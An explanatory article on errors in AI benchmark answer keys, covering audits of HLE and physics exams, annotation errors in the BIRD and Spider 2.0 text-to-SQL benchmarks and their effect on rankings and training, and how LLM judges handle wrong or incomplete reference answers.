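FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, tested them on HLE and noticed odd answers in the key. In July 2025, after an audit by experts and AI tools, it reported that 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted directly with published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer in the key was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms, each lasting about a millisecond. FutureHouse objected that oganesson does not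 occur naturally on Earth and probably isn't even a gas. It blamed the incentive to write questions that models fail, and released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, ran their own check and added the result to their paper. They estimated an error rate of 18% on a similar set of questions, or 25% under a stricter way of counting that was closer to FutureHouse's. The two sides therefore differed less over the questions themselves than over how much disagreement with an answer in the key should make it count as wrong.

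Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked the whole exam for the Chinese company Alibaba. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and the explanation behind the answer, while several models tried the question eight times. Two teams of experts then proposed repairs separately, and a third group chose between them:

| Verdict | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as published | 668 | 26.7% |
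| Repaired | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Undecided | 689 | 27.6% |

Some repairs don't affect scores because they changed only the explanation, which graders ignore. On the text questions whose wording or answer changed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved by 38 points, from 14% to 52%. On all text questions, it improved by 10 points, from 33% to 43%. If the other questions contributed nothing to the rise, about 26% of the text questions had a changed wording or answer. The same calculation for six other models gives 24% to 29%. None of the seven models overtook another, though GPT-5.2 narrowed the leader's advantage from seven points to five.

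By September 2026, models had improved enough to make wrong keys the main reason for failure in one subject. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of HLE's 202 text-only physics questions. It failed 98 of them every time. Physicists, most of them at Yale, then looked for the cause:

| Cause of the failure | Questions |
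|---|---|
| Faulty question or key | 86 |
| Correct answer that the grader misjudged | 4 |
| Error by the model | 8 |

The organisers had selected these questions because earlier models failed them, and the audit reviewed only those that a stronger model also failed. As the formula predicts, most of the reviewed questions (88%) were faulty. This means at least 43% of the 202 questions are faulty, and the true share may be higher, because nobody reviewed the questions that the stronger model passed.

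One of the wrong keys is easy to spot. The question concerns the angles between four stars as two observers see them, and asks for the value of (1 − cos *θ*₁₄) / (1 − cos *θ*₃₄). The key gives −√2, but a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the top nor the bottom of the fraction can be negative. Whoever wrote the key had the right formula but made a mistake in the last step. The model gave the correct answer, 2 − √2.

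When Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The rise adds little support to the physicists' verdicts that those questions were faulty, because removing any 86 questions that the model always fails would raise its score to about 82%. The paper's results on CMT-Benchmark, an exam of 50 questions about the physics of materials, are better evidence. Specialists reviewed every question, whether or not the model had failed it. They found 30 faulty, repaired 29 and removed one. The model's score then rose from 61% to 87% on almost the same set of questions.

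### Research problems with unpublished answers

Wrong keys can also arise without a filter that favours them. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics for 50 problems whose answers they had worked out but not published. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers kept problems that models could solve, so their selection did not favour wrong keys. They also asked for numerical answers, because a formula can be written in many forms and a grader may not recognise them all.

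OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, solved 49 of the 50 problems. At first it seemed to have failed several others, but the specialists rechecked those problems and found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once they corrected these errors, all of Astra's answers to those problems were right. Two other problems did not specify a convention, so the researchers accepted any convention the models had used. The one problem Astra failed, which no model solved, asks for the equation behind a plotted curve.

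No answer key had been published, so Astra could not have memorised correct answers from one, and it could hardly have learned the specialists' private mistakes from the published literature. But some specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that answers leaked. The AI tools could also have introduced into a key the same mistakes that Astra makes. If Astra and a specialist made the same error, their answers matched and nobody rechecked the problem.

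### Looking for memorised keys

Answer keys to older exams have been online for years, so a model's high score may come partly from memory. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* regraded GPT-5.5's existing answers after lexicographers corrected the labels of 211 items in its word-meaning test. GPT-5.5 gained 190 marks and lost 5. A model that had memorised the old labels would have lost marks on most of these items.

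However, the researchers had used GPT-5.5 to help choose the items. They ran it in eight variants and sent an item to the lexicographers only if at least six variants gave an answer that differed from the item's label. If GPT-5.5 had memorised a wrong label and repeated it, that item would probably never have reached the lexicographers. The loss of only 5 marks therefore can't show how often the model repeats wrong labels.

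The selection did not determine what the lexicographers would decide. Three of them worked separately, without knowing which meaning was the old label or which one a model preferred, and a meaning needed two votes to become the label. They reviewed 363 items:

| Decision | Items |
|---|---|
| New label, and GPT-5.5 gained a mark | 190 |
| New label, and GPT-5.5 lost a mark | 5 |
| New label, and no change in GPT-5.5's mark | 16 |
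| Old label confirmed | 96 |
| Item removed because no meaning won two votes | 56 |

When GPT-5.5's answer differed from the label, the lexicographers judged the model's answer correct about half of the time and the label correct about a quarter of the time. That is an impressive result for the model, since another team had already corrected the labels once, but replacing the label with the model's answer in all of these cases would have introduced many new errors.

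Other systems provide a fairer test of memorisation because they had less influence on the choice of items. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained 177 marks and lost 17. ConSeC, an older system trained on human labels from a separate collection of texts, gained 113 and lost 79. The lost marks are for items where the system had given the old, wrong label, which were 8% of the 211 items for Claude and 37% for ConSeC. Claude may still share training data and tendencies with GPT-5.5, which would make its answers differ from the same labels.

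These results make it unlikely that the leading models got their scores by reciting the old labels wholesale. They don't rule out memorisation, because a model could remember thousands of correct labels, which the test can't detect, or remember a wrong one and reject it. The results also don't carry over to benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, where remembering the accepted fix helps much more than remembering a label does here.

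### Who should decide

If a model and the key disagree and either may be right, someone else has to decide which is correct. Whoever wrote the key knows what they meant to ask, and when they admit a mistake, as the physicists in TheoPhysEval did, that is strong evidence that the key is wrong. But key writers may also defend a wrong key, or accept a persuasive wrong answer from a model they believe is better than they are.

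The judge doesn't have to know more than the model, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. For example, any student of trigonometry could check the key to the question about the four stars and find that it is wrong. Factual questions are harder to settle. FutureHouse compared the keys with published research, but published papers also contradict one another.

A specialist who solves the question before seeing either answer is less likely to favour one of them. Ansari and colleagues had to work this way with CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics challenges, because its official answers are secret. Their specialists wrote their own solutions to 56 of the challenges. With the original wording, GPT-5.6-Sol's answers matched these solutions 83% of the time, although its official score on all 70 was 32%. The difference suggests that much correct work was marked wrong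 because of errors in the official answers or the grading. However, the specialists were allowed to use AI tools, so their solutions may not be fully independent of the model's.

The reviewers of the HLE physics questions were less protected from the model's influence, because they saw its answer and a preliminary review written by AI before they decided. When two of them reviewed the same question, they disagreed about the cause of the failure in 24 of 84 cases, and a third reviewer decided. Some of these disagreements were only about whether the error was in the key or the grading.

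A vote among models would be quicker but unreliable. In the word-sense study, the leading models agreed with one another more often than the lexicographers did on the disputed items, and some of the models' shared answers were wrong. For the word "negotiation" in "a 180-page negotiation text", three models chose the same meaning and all three lexicographers chose another. Zhai and colleagues therefore treated agreement among models as a reason to recheck a question, but never as proof of an answer.

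Reviewers should also check a random sample of the questions on which the model and the key agree, because any mistakes they share will be among those questions. The word-sense researchers did not do this for the 4,554 labels that the lexicographers never saw. Instead, they checked those labels with five other families of models, and all five rejected only 16 of them. The true number of errors could be much higher if the models make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the labels.

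## Database queries graded against one gold query

In the exam audits, wrong answer keys mostly caused models to lose marks they deserved. For database queries, researchers have also traced how annotators' mistakes affect the ranking of competing systems and the models trained on the mistaken annotations.

A database stores information in tables, and people retrieve it with queries in a language called SQL. A text-to-SQL system writes the query from a question in plain language. Each benchmark item has a question, a database and one gold query written by a human annotator, often with a hint such as the meaning of a technical term. The grader runs the model's query and the gold query on the database and marks the model right if the results match.

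BIRD, the most popular benchmark, has more than 12,700 questions about 95 databases in fields including hockey and healthcare, according to its website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. The test set is secret, so researchers mostly use the 1,534-question development set, Dev, or Mini-Dev, a subset of 498 of those questions. A second benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow, has 547 harder questions about business databases that average 812 columns.

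### How a right query fails and a wrong one passes

One question in BIRD's training set asks how many male users have posted a tweet with more than 1,000 likes. The annotator's query counted tweets instead of users. To count each user once, a query needs the keyword DISTINCT. The effect depends on what the database contains:

| Popular tweets by men | Result without DISTINCT | Result with DISTINCT |
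|---|---|---|
| Two by Ali, one by Ben | 3 | 2 |
| One by Ali, one by Ben | 2 | 2 |

With the first set of tweets, a model whose query counts distinct users gets the right answer, 2, but fails because the gold query returns 3. Correcting the gold query solves that problem. But with the second set, a query without DISTINCT also returns 2, so it passes even when the gold query is right, because the two queries are compared on only one database, which is a single test input.

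Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, measured how often this happens. For each query they took from those that had passed the comparison during a model's training, they used a program called VeriEQL to search for a small database on which it and the gold query would give different results. On average, VeriEQL found one for 32.8% of the queries. Some of these queries may still be acceptable, because a query can differ from the gold query in a detail that the question leaves open.

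A gold query can also be incomplete. If a question asks for any two papers by an author, the gold query returns two particular papers, and a model that names two others is marked wrong. For such items, Zhu, Choi and colleagues changed the gold query to return all the author's papers and accepted any two of them.

### Four kinds of annotation error

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited Mini-Dev and the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow items with public gold queries. They sorted the errors into four patterns, and an item can have more than one:

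| Error | Items in BIRD Mini-Dev | Items in Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't do what the question asks | 77 | 37 |
| The query misuses the data or the structure of the database | 152 | 44 |
| The query or hint relies on a mistake about the subject | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 |
| At least one of these | 263 of 498 (52.8%) | 76 of 121 (62.8%) |

A Spider item illustrates the first pattern. It asks for the weather in July 2019 within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The database's function for creating a point takes longitude first, but the annotator entered the numbers in the question's order. The gold query therefore searches near latitude 51.5 and longitude 26.75, which is in north-western Ukraine, about 3,400 km away. A model that uses the function correctly fails, while one that copies the question's order passes.

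The third pattern occurs in a BIRD question about which state special school has the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The hint defines this range as "K-12", and the gold query ranks schools by K-12 enrolment, which includes kindergarten. Suppose one school has 400 pupils, 100 of them in kindergarten, and another has 350, 10 of them in kindergarten. The gold query returns the first school, although the second has more pupils in grades 1 through 12 (340 versus 300).

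A model that follows the hint will use the same column, so this mistake won't necessarily lower its score. The item's other fault is more likely to lower it. Some rows of the table describe school districts, and the gold query doesn't exclude them. To repair the item, Jin and colleagues changed the question to ask about K-12 and added the missing condition to the query.

Ambiguous questions count as errors too. One BIRD question asks for a doctor's diagnosis, which two tables record separately. On seven Spider items, a model fails if it leaves quotation marks in its output. The gold queries happen to remove them, but the questions don't mention this.

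### How many items are faulty

For the audit, an AI agent running on OpenAI's o3 examined each item by sending test queries to the database, and wrote a report on anything suspicious. It flagged 274 of the 498 Mini-Dev items. Two of the four researchers checked each flagged item separately, and all four discussed any disagreement. They confirmed 228 of the flagged items, then looked for the same mistakes in items the agent had passed, and added the errors from an earlier review by the company Arcwise.

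Arcwise had found errors in 161 items, or 32.3%. The agent found 138 of these. If it found the same proportion of all the errors, the total would be

228 × 161 / 138 = 266

This is close to the 263 that Jin and colleagues report. But both searches probably found the errors that are easier to notice, so the true number could be higher. When Zhu, Choi and colleagues used the agent on BIRD's training set, experts examined every item before reading the agent's reports, and the agent had found only 24.5% of the errors.

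A stricter definition of an error gives a lower figure. If none of the 78 ambiguous items has another fault, 185 items, or 37%, have a definite error. *MCI-SQL* (2026), by a separate team, corrected 412 items in the whole of Dev, or 27%. Estimates range from about a quarter to a half, depending on how closely the reviewers looked and what they counted as an error.

Some errors don't change the grade. BIRD reports that data engineers and database students scored 92.96% on the secret test set. If that set has as many errors as Mini-Dev, either many of the errors leave the query's result unchanged or they often made the same mistakes as the annotators. The test set may also have fewer errors than Mini-Dev, but outsiders can't check.

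### Sixteen systems rescored

To find out how much the errors affect scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 items at random from Dev and corrected the 48 that they considered faulty. They changed 41 gold queries, 19 questions and 17 hints. For six items they also changed the database so that wrong queries would no longer pass. The question for one of these items is which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, so sorting them puts a lap of 11 minutes before one of 1 minute 30 seconds. The existing times hadn't exposed this mistake, so the researchers added an invented driver with a lap of just over 11 minutes.

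They then ran all 16 open-source systems from BIRD's leaderboard that they could reproduce, on both the original and the corrected items. On average, the corrections turned 16.4 failures into passes and 8.0 passes into failures. Twelve systems improved and four got worse. The largest gain was by CHESS, which rose from 62% to 81%, and the largest loss was by SFT CodeS-15B, which fell from 56% to 52%. These are changes of +19 and −4 points, or 31% and −7% of the original scores. The order changed a great deal:

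| System | Place on original items | Place on corrected items |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS and SFT CodeS-15B, the two extremes, show why corrections affect systems differently. On five items, CHESS included DISTINCT where the annotator had wrongly left it out, so it was marked wrong. On two of those items, SFT CodeS-15B also left it out and was marked correct. In terms of the earlier formula, SFT CodeS-15B matched wrong keys more often than CHESS did.

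Some systems may have picked up the annotators' habits from BIRD's training set. Contextual-SQL chooses between candidate queries with a model trained on that set, and OpenSearch-SQL looks up worked examples from training data. These two systems lost the most passes, 14 each. But OmniSQL's developers also used the set for training, and its score rose, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Wretblad, Riseby and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar reversal in *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*. After they corrected BIRD's gold queries, models with a plain prompt outperformed the most elaborate prompting methods.

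### What 100 items can show

Jin and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to compare the rankings. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. With the original labels, the ranking on the 100 items correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on all of Dev, so the sample was fairly typical. The rankings before and after correction correlated at only 0.32.

That second figure is imprecise because it is based on 16 systems. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the corrected ranking could be unrelated to the original or quite similar to it. Each item is also worth a full point, and many systems had similar scores. GSR's score rose by 3%, but it fell nine places because other systems' scores rose more.

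CHESS gained 26 marks and lost 4 on the corrected items, which is too large a gain to be an accident of which items the researchers drew. SFT CodeS-15B gained 9 and lost 13, a difference that another sample could easily reverse. CHESS's net gain was 22 marks on the corrected items but only 19 overall, so it lost a net three marks on items that hadn't needed correction, perhaps because it doesn't write the same query every time.

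Some of the change comes from the rewritten questions. When the researchers corrected only the gold queries, the ranking correlated at 0.59 with the ranking after all the corrections. A system that does better on a clearer question may not have answered the original one correctly. The experiment therefore shows that these errors can change individual scores a lot, but it doesn't show which system is best.

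### Training on the annotators' mistakes

Half of *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) concerns mathematics problems, and the other half tests how training on BIRD's errors affects models. The researchers drew 600 items at random from BIRD's training set. One of them proposed corrections, a second checked them, and another settled disagreements. They corrected 372 items, or 62%.

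They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original items and again on the corrected ones. During training, a program runs each query the model writes and rewards it if its result matches the gold query's. If the gold query wrongly leaves out DISTINCT, the program rewards queries that also leave it out and gives no reward to correct queries that return a different number, so training makes the mistake more likely.

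Models trained on the original items were less accurate in every comparison, by what Zhu and Kang report as 5.7% to 12.1%. These figures are almost certainly percentage points. A later paper by Zhu, Choi and colleagues gives the difference between 93.8% and 88.2% as "5.6%", though the relative difference would be more than 6%. A survey, *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), also gives the gains in that line of work as "absolute points".

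The test was Mini-Dev with Arcwise's corrections. On an uncorrected test, the models trained on the original items could have scored points by repeating the annotators' mistakes, which would have hidden the damage or made it look like improvement.

Jin and colleagues counted about 100 items in that test that still have errors after Arcwise's corrections. If these errors resemble those in the training set, they favour the models trained on the original data, and the real gap is larger than the measured one. Zhu and Kang's appendix also lists 588 corrected training items and 600 originals, but having fewer items is unlikely to have helped the models trained on corrected data.

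Zhu, Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 2,500 corrected items, and also measured the model before training. Training Kimi-K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on BIRD's original training set lowered its accuracy by 5.0 to 7.0 points, even though that set is nearly four times as large as the corrected one. With the same rewards, accuracy was 13.9 to 17.1 points higher after training on the corrected items than after training on the originals. In another test, a model trained on uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it.

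The same research group corrected the training items and much of this test, so the models might only have learned the group's conventions, such as how to treat ties. Results on Spider 2.0, whose gold queries were written by a different team, make this less likely. There, a second model scored 11.8 to 14.0 points higher when trained on the corrected BIRD items than when trained on the originals.

### Later corrections by the benchmark teams

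The BIRD team has long invited reports of errors. In September 2023 it checked every item in Dev and fixed all the errors it found, which raised GPT-4's score from 46.4% to 49.2%. The later audits found many errors that this check had missed. In September 2025 the team published a filtered version of BIRD's training set, with 6,600 items instead of about 9,500.

BIRD (2025) released another revision of Dev on 6 November 2025, about two months before Jin and colleagues published their audit. Five doctoral researchers had led a review of every item, and the team thanked Arcwise, among others, for its suggestions. The 52.8% error rate applies to an older version and may not hold for this one.

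The Spider 2.0 team updated its gold queries and repaired its grading program in October 2025, also after Jin and colleagues had collected their data. By May 2026, the best score on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard was 90.3%. If 62.8% of the items were still faulty, that system must have passed at least 85% of the faulty ones. The score may be this high because the update fixed many of the faulty items, or because the errors often leave the result unchanged. Developers could also have adjusted their systems to the gold answers, public since December 2024.

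A stored answer can become wrong when the database behind it changes, even if the annotator made no mistake. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* therefore recommends testing on a fixed copy of the data.

Some questions still have more than one valid answer after careful correction. Zhu, Choi and colleagues examined 64 failures by their best model on two corrected versions of Mini-Dev, and concluded that in 44 of them the model had interpreted the question reasonably but differently from the gold query. They were judging their own model, but some of the questions are clearly ambiguous. One asks about "Fresno schools", which could mean schools in the city of Fresno, California, or in the county of the same name. The BIRD team calls ambiguity "an inherent feature of natural language" and plans a version of the benchmark in which a model can ask the user what they mean.

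## Language models that grade against a reference answer

A program can compare the results of two database queries exactly. Answers in ordinary language are harder to compare, because people can phrase the same answer in many ways. At first, researchers graded such answers by matching words. Now they often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer to be graded, and returns a verdict.

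### Matching words

The strictest rule, exact match, accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference, apart from details such as capital letters. If the reference is "Jane Austen", the answer "It was Jane Austen" fails. A looser rule accepts any answer that contains the reference, so it would also accept "Charlotte Brontë, not Jane Austen". *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports a test of both rules on 115 correct answers and 26 wrong ones. Exact match rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. The looser rule rejected only 19 of the correct answers but accepted two of the wrong ones.

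Exact match works poorly for translations because two good translators rarely write the same sentence. BLEU, a measure that Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, gives partial credit. It calculates the share of a translation's words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also occur in a reference translation. It then combines the four shares and lowers the score if the translation is too short. Papineni and colleagues allowed several references for each sentence because translators choose and order words differently. A sequence counts if it occurs in any of them.

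Suppose the only reference is "The meeting was put off until Friday":

| Translation | Words found in the reference | Pairs of words found |
|---|---|---|
| They postponed the meeting to Friday | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| The meeting was put off until Monday | 6 of 7 | 5 of 6 |

The second translation gets the day wrong but scores higher. Adding the reference "They postponed the meeting until Friday" raises the first translation to 5 of 6 words and 3 of 5 pairs, which is still lower than the second translation's score. The extra reference makes the key more complete, but BLEU still counts the wrong day as only one unmatched word.

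### Giving a judge the answer key

An LLM judge can recognise that "postponed" and "put off" mean the same thing. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, compared such judges with people on 400 quiz questions, each with a list of accepted answers. The task was easy for people, who agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Exact match agreed with people 26 percentage points less often. The best LLM judges came much closer, but their scores could still differ from people's by up to 5 points.

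Several weaker judges sometimes rejected an answer copied word for word from the reference list, or accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a quiz question. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gave "Edward" and "Mary" instead of "Edward VI" and "Mary I". Simply checking whether the answer contained the reference ranked the nine tested models almost exactly as people did, and as well as GPT-4 Turbo did. This method's scores were less accurate, but its errors affected the models in similar ways.

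Developers usually tell the judge to trust the reference. The prompt in *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), which tests models on legal documents, calls the reference "the authoritative ground truth". In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, the judge assesses how well an essay agrees with the reference solution.

A judge that follows this instruction passes on every error in the references, but one that overrides a reference may replace it with a wrong answer of its own. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 references are wrong, and that the judge would get 10% of the questions wrong, independently of the references. If it always follows the references, it grades 50 questions against a wrong answer. If it always uses its own answers, it corrects 45 of those errors but introduces 95 new ones, leaving 100. Overriding helps only if the judge is wrong less often than the reference, which is Wayne's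 condition for using an oracle.

### Swapping the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. They took questions from four collections and replaced each reference with a false one. In a "random swap", the false reference was another question's answer of the same type, such as a number or a person. For a question about how many campuses the University of California has, the swap changed the reference from 10 to 126.

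GPT-4o then wrote two sentences for each question, one giving the original answer and one giving the false answer. The judges graded both sentences against both references:

| Reference | Answer to be graded | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | There are 10 campuses | Correct |
| 10 | There are 126 campuses | Incorrect |
| 126 | There are 10 campuses | Incorrect |
| 126 | There are 126 campuses | Correct |

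A judge's accuracy with the original references is the share of its verdicts in the first two pairings that match the expected verdicts. Its accuracy with the swapped references is the same share for the last two pairings. A judge that rejects every answer scores 50% on both measures.

The drops were largest on SciQ, a collection of science questions. The last two columns show what the judges accepted when the reference was false:

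| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | False answers accepted (they match the swapped reference) | True answers accepted (they contradict it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99% | 8% |

GPT-4o accepted about one answer in seven, whether or not the answer matched the swapped reference. It apparently rejected true answers because they contradicted the reference, and false answers because they were false. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, a smaller model that writes out its reasoning first, instead accepted 93% of the false answers and 76% of the true ones, so support from either the reference or its own knowledge was usually enough for it to accept an answer.

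Lee and colleagues conclude that judges don't overcome this weakness as they become more capable, but their evidence supports this only for model size. On SciQ, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 lost 42 points when the references were swapped, and the 72-billion-parameter version lost 58. With thinking, however, Qwen-3-30B's loss fell from 49 points to 14. GPT-5, the most capable judge they tested, never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four collections, so the conclusion doesn't hold for it, and stronger models have come out since.

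The experiment scores a judge as correct when it follows the reference. This makes sense when the right answer has changed since the judge's training or differs between countries. But all the swapped references were false, so GPT-5's high accuracy means it marked nearly all the false answers correct.

Real answer keys rarely contain errors as absurd as 126 campuses. Lee and colleagues also tried "plausible swaps", such as saying that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. On SciQ, GPT-4o then rejected 94% of the true answers and GPT-5 rejected 96%. GPT-4o accepted 61% of the false answers, while GPT-5 accepted nearly all of them. When a reference contains a believable mistake, either judge will probably mark a correct answer wrong, and GPT-5, which follows instructions better, is more likely than GPT-4o to accept an answer that repeats the mistake.

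When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference, its loss on SciQ's random swaps fell from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66. In all 50 examples of this reasoning that they inspected, GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to override the reference. They suggest training judges on examples where the reference conflicts with what the judge knows. Such training would need reliable grades, since judges trained on human grades inherit the graders' biases and inconsistencies, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out.

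### Correct answers that the references leave out

A judge can also follow a reference too closely when the reference is incomplete or out of date. One quiz question asks for the largest city in Ohio. Every reference answer is Cleveland, but Columbus is now larger. A judge that saw only the references gave "Columbus" no marks.

Feng and colleagues found that a judge that compared 624 answers with the references made 66 false rejections and 5 false acceptances. Most of the false rejections occurred where the references were incomplete. In a separate audit of 52 questions, 11 of the reference lists were partly wrong.

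They also examined 26 answers that were wrong according to the references but that human annotators judged correct after looking up the facts. Judges that had only the references gave these answers 0.29 to 0.34 of a mark on average. Judges that received facts retrieved from outside sources gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

False rejections can affect how developers set up a system, as well as its score. Many systems answer only when their confidence is high enough, and developers use graded answers to choose how to calculate that confidence. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the grade (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. Feng and colleagues give the example of a correct answer to which one method assigned a confidence of 100% and another 72%:

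| Grade for the correct answer | Brier score at 100% confidence | Brier score at 72% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.08 |
| Wrong (false rejection) | 1 | 0.52 |

Rejecting correct answers makes the less confident method look better. In a pilot with 141 answers, Feng and colleagues used exact match to choose the methods and let the system answer only at 80% confidence or more. The system then gave 57 fewer correct answers per 100 questions, and only 8 fewer wrong ones, than it did with the model's own stated confidence. On a second set of questions, the two methods differed much less under human grading, and the difference could have been due to chance.

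### Judges that write their own reference

When no answer key exists, developers can ask the judge to answer the question first and use its answer as the reference. MT-Bench, a widely used test of conversation, has references written by a language model, and many of them were wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) corrected the wrong ones by hand. They also wrote a new benchmark of 160 business and finance questions, with references by human experts, and collected human verdicts on 1,200 answers by AI models.

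They measured how well judges agreed with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The results for GPT-4o on one of two grading tasks depended heavily on whether it could answer the question itself:

| GPT-4o's own answer to the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
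| Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o's own answer helped it grade when that answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. A human reference helped in both cases, and helped most on questions GPT-4o couldn't answer. If the judge answers most questions correctly, the average over all questions can hide the harm from its wrong answers.

The human reference may have an advantage in this comparison. The annotators also graded against a reference, and were instructed to grade "as if the reference is correct" and report any errors in a separate note. A judge with the same reference would therefore agree with them more often. Still, the reference's correctness seems to matter more than who wrote it, because references written by GPT-4o worked nearly as well once people had confirmed they were correct.

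Krumdick and colleagues also gave judges deliberately wrong references, and the judges then rejected many correct answers. Unrelated references did not have this effect, so a slightly wrong reference can be worse than an irrelevant one or none at all. Only GPT-4o sometimes detected the error and overrode the reference. In one case, the reference had the definitions of an annuity (which provides a regular income) and an IRA (an American retirement account) the wrong way round. GPT-4o pointed this out and correctly accepted an answer that contradicted the reference.

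Judges were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they had written themselves. This bias was especially strong when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as the reference. A model that grades itself this way can repeat its mistake when grading and mark the wrong answer correct.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested self-written references with 11 judges. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the method improved a judge's verdicts only if the judge could answer more than half of the questions correctly. They expect this threshold to vary between exams. Without references, a judge's ability to answer a question was only weakly related to its ability to grade other models' answers to it. Using the judge's own answer as the reference made this relationship much stronger, so developers could choose the model with the best exam results as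 the judge. The stronger relationship also means that the judge is least reliable on the hardest questions, where developers most need help with grading.

### What the remedies fix and what they cost

| Remedy | Errors it can remove | Errors that remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several references | False rejections of alternative answers | Errors in the references, and alternatives nobody listed | Expert time for every question |
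| Retrieved evidence | False rejections caused by incomplete or outdated references | Errors in the evidence or in how the judge reads it | More computation for every answer |
| Permission to abstain | Verdicts that the judge has no basis for | Answers without a grade | Someone else must grade them |
| Human review of disagreements | Errors on which graders differ | Errors that all the graders share | Human time for the disputed answers |

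Listing more answers works best for short factual questions. For example, one question asks where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from, and its references name only the suburb of Moonee Ponds. Adding the city, Melbourne, would help. But adding "Columbus" to the Ohio list would not remove "Cleveland", so the judge would accept both. Long answers need more work, though Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that people can check model-written references instead of writing their own.

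Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm that retrieves its evidence from Wikipedia. It searches using only the question, so a wrong answer can't influence what it finds. If an answer matches a reference, FactForm normally accepts it. Otherwise it relies on the evidence, and falls back on the judge's own knowledge only if the evidence doesn't settle the matter. They compared it with ordinary judges on new answers, about half of which the references had rejected:

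| Grader | Credit withheld from correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judge with references only | 19.8% | 2.7% | $0.0008 |
| FactForm | 8.2% | 7.3% | $0.0034 |

FactForm withheld less than half as much credit from correct answers, but gave more credit to wrong ones. In one case, it accepted 9 as the Beaufort wind scale number for a gale, although the reference answer was 8, because its loosely worded evidence mentioned both. Adding the same evidence to the yes-or-no judge's prompt barely reduced its false rejections, so the rule that evidence can outweigh the references seems to matter as much as the evidence itself.

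The results also depend on the judge model. Feng and colleagues ran the main test with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When they used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra instead, FactForm was no more accurate than the ordinary judges on the answers they all graded. FactForm also adds little when the references are complete and current, and the ordinary judge is cheaper.

A judge that can abstain doesn't have to guess, but developers must decide how to count the answers it doesn't grade. Of the answers that Feng and colleagues' earlier graders marked "cannot judge", 79% to 89% were correct, so counting them as failures would reject many correct answers. But 82% of the graded answers in the pilot were correct anyway, so the abstentions don't show that judges are more likely to abstain on correct answers. Under the ordinary prompts, Terra declined to grade 8% to 13% of answers, leaving many for someone else to grade.

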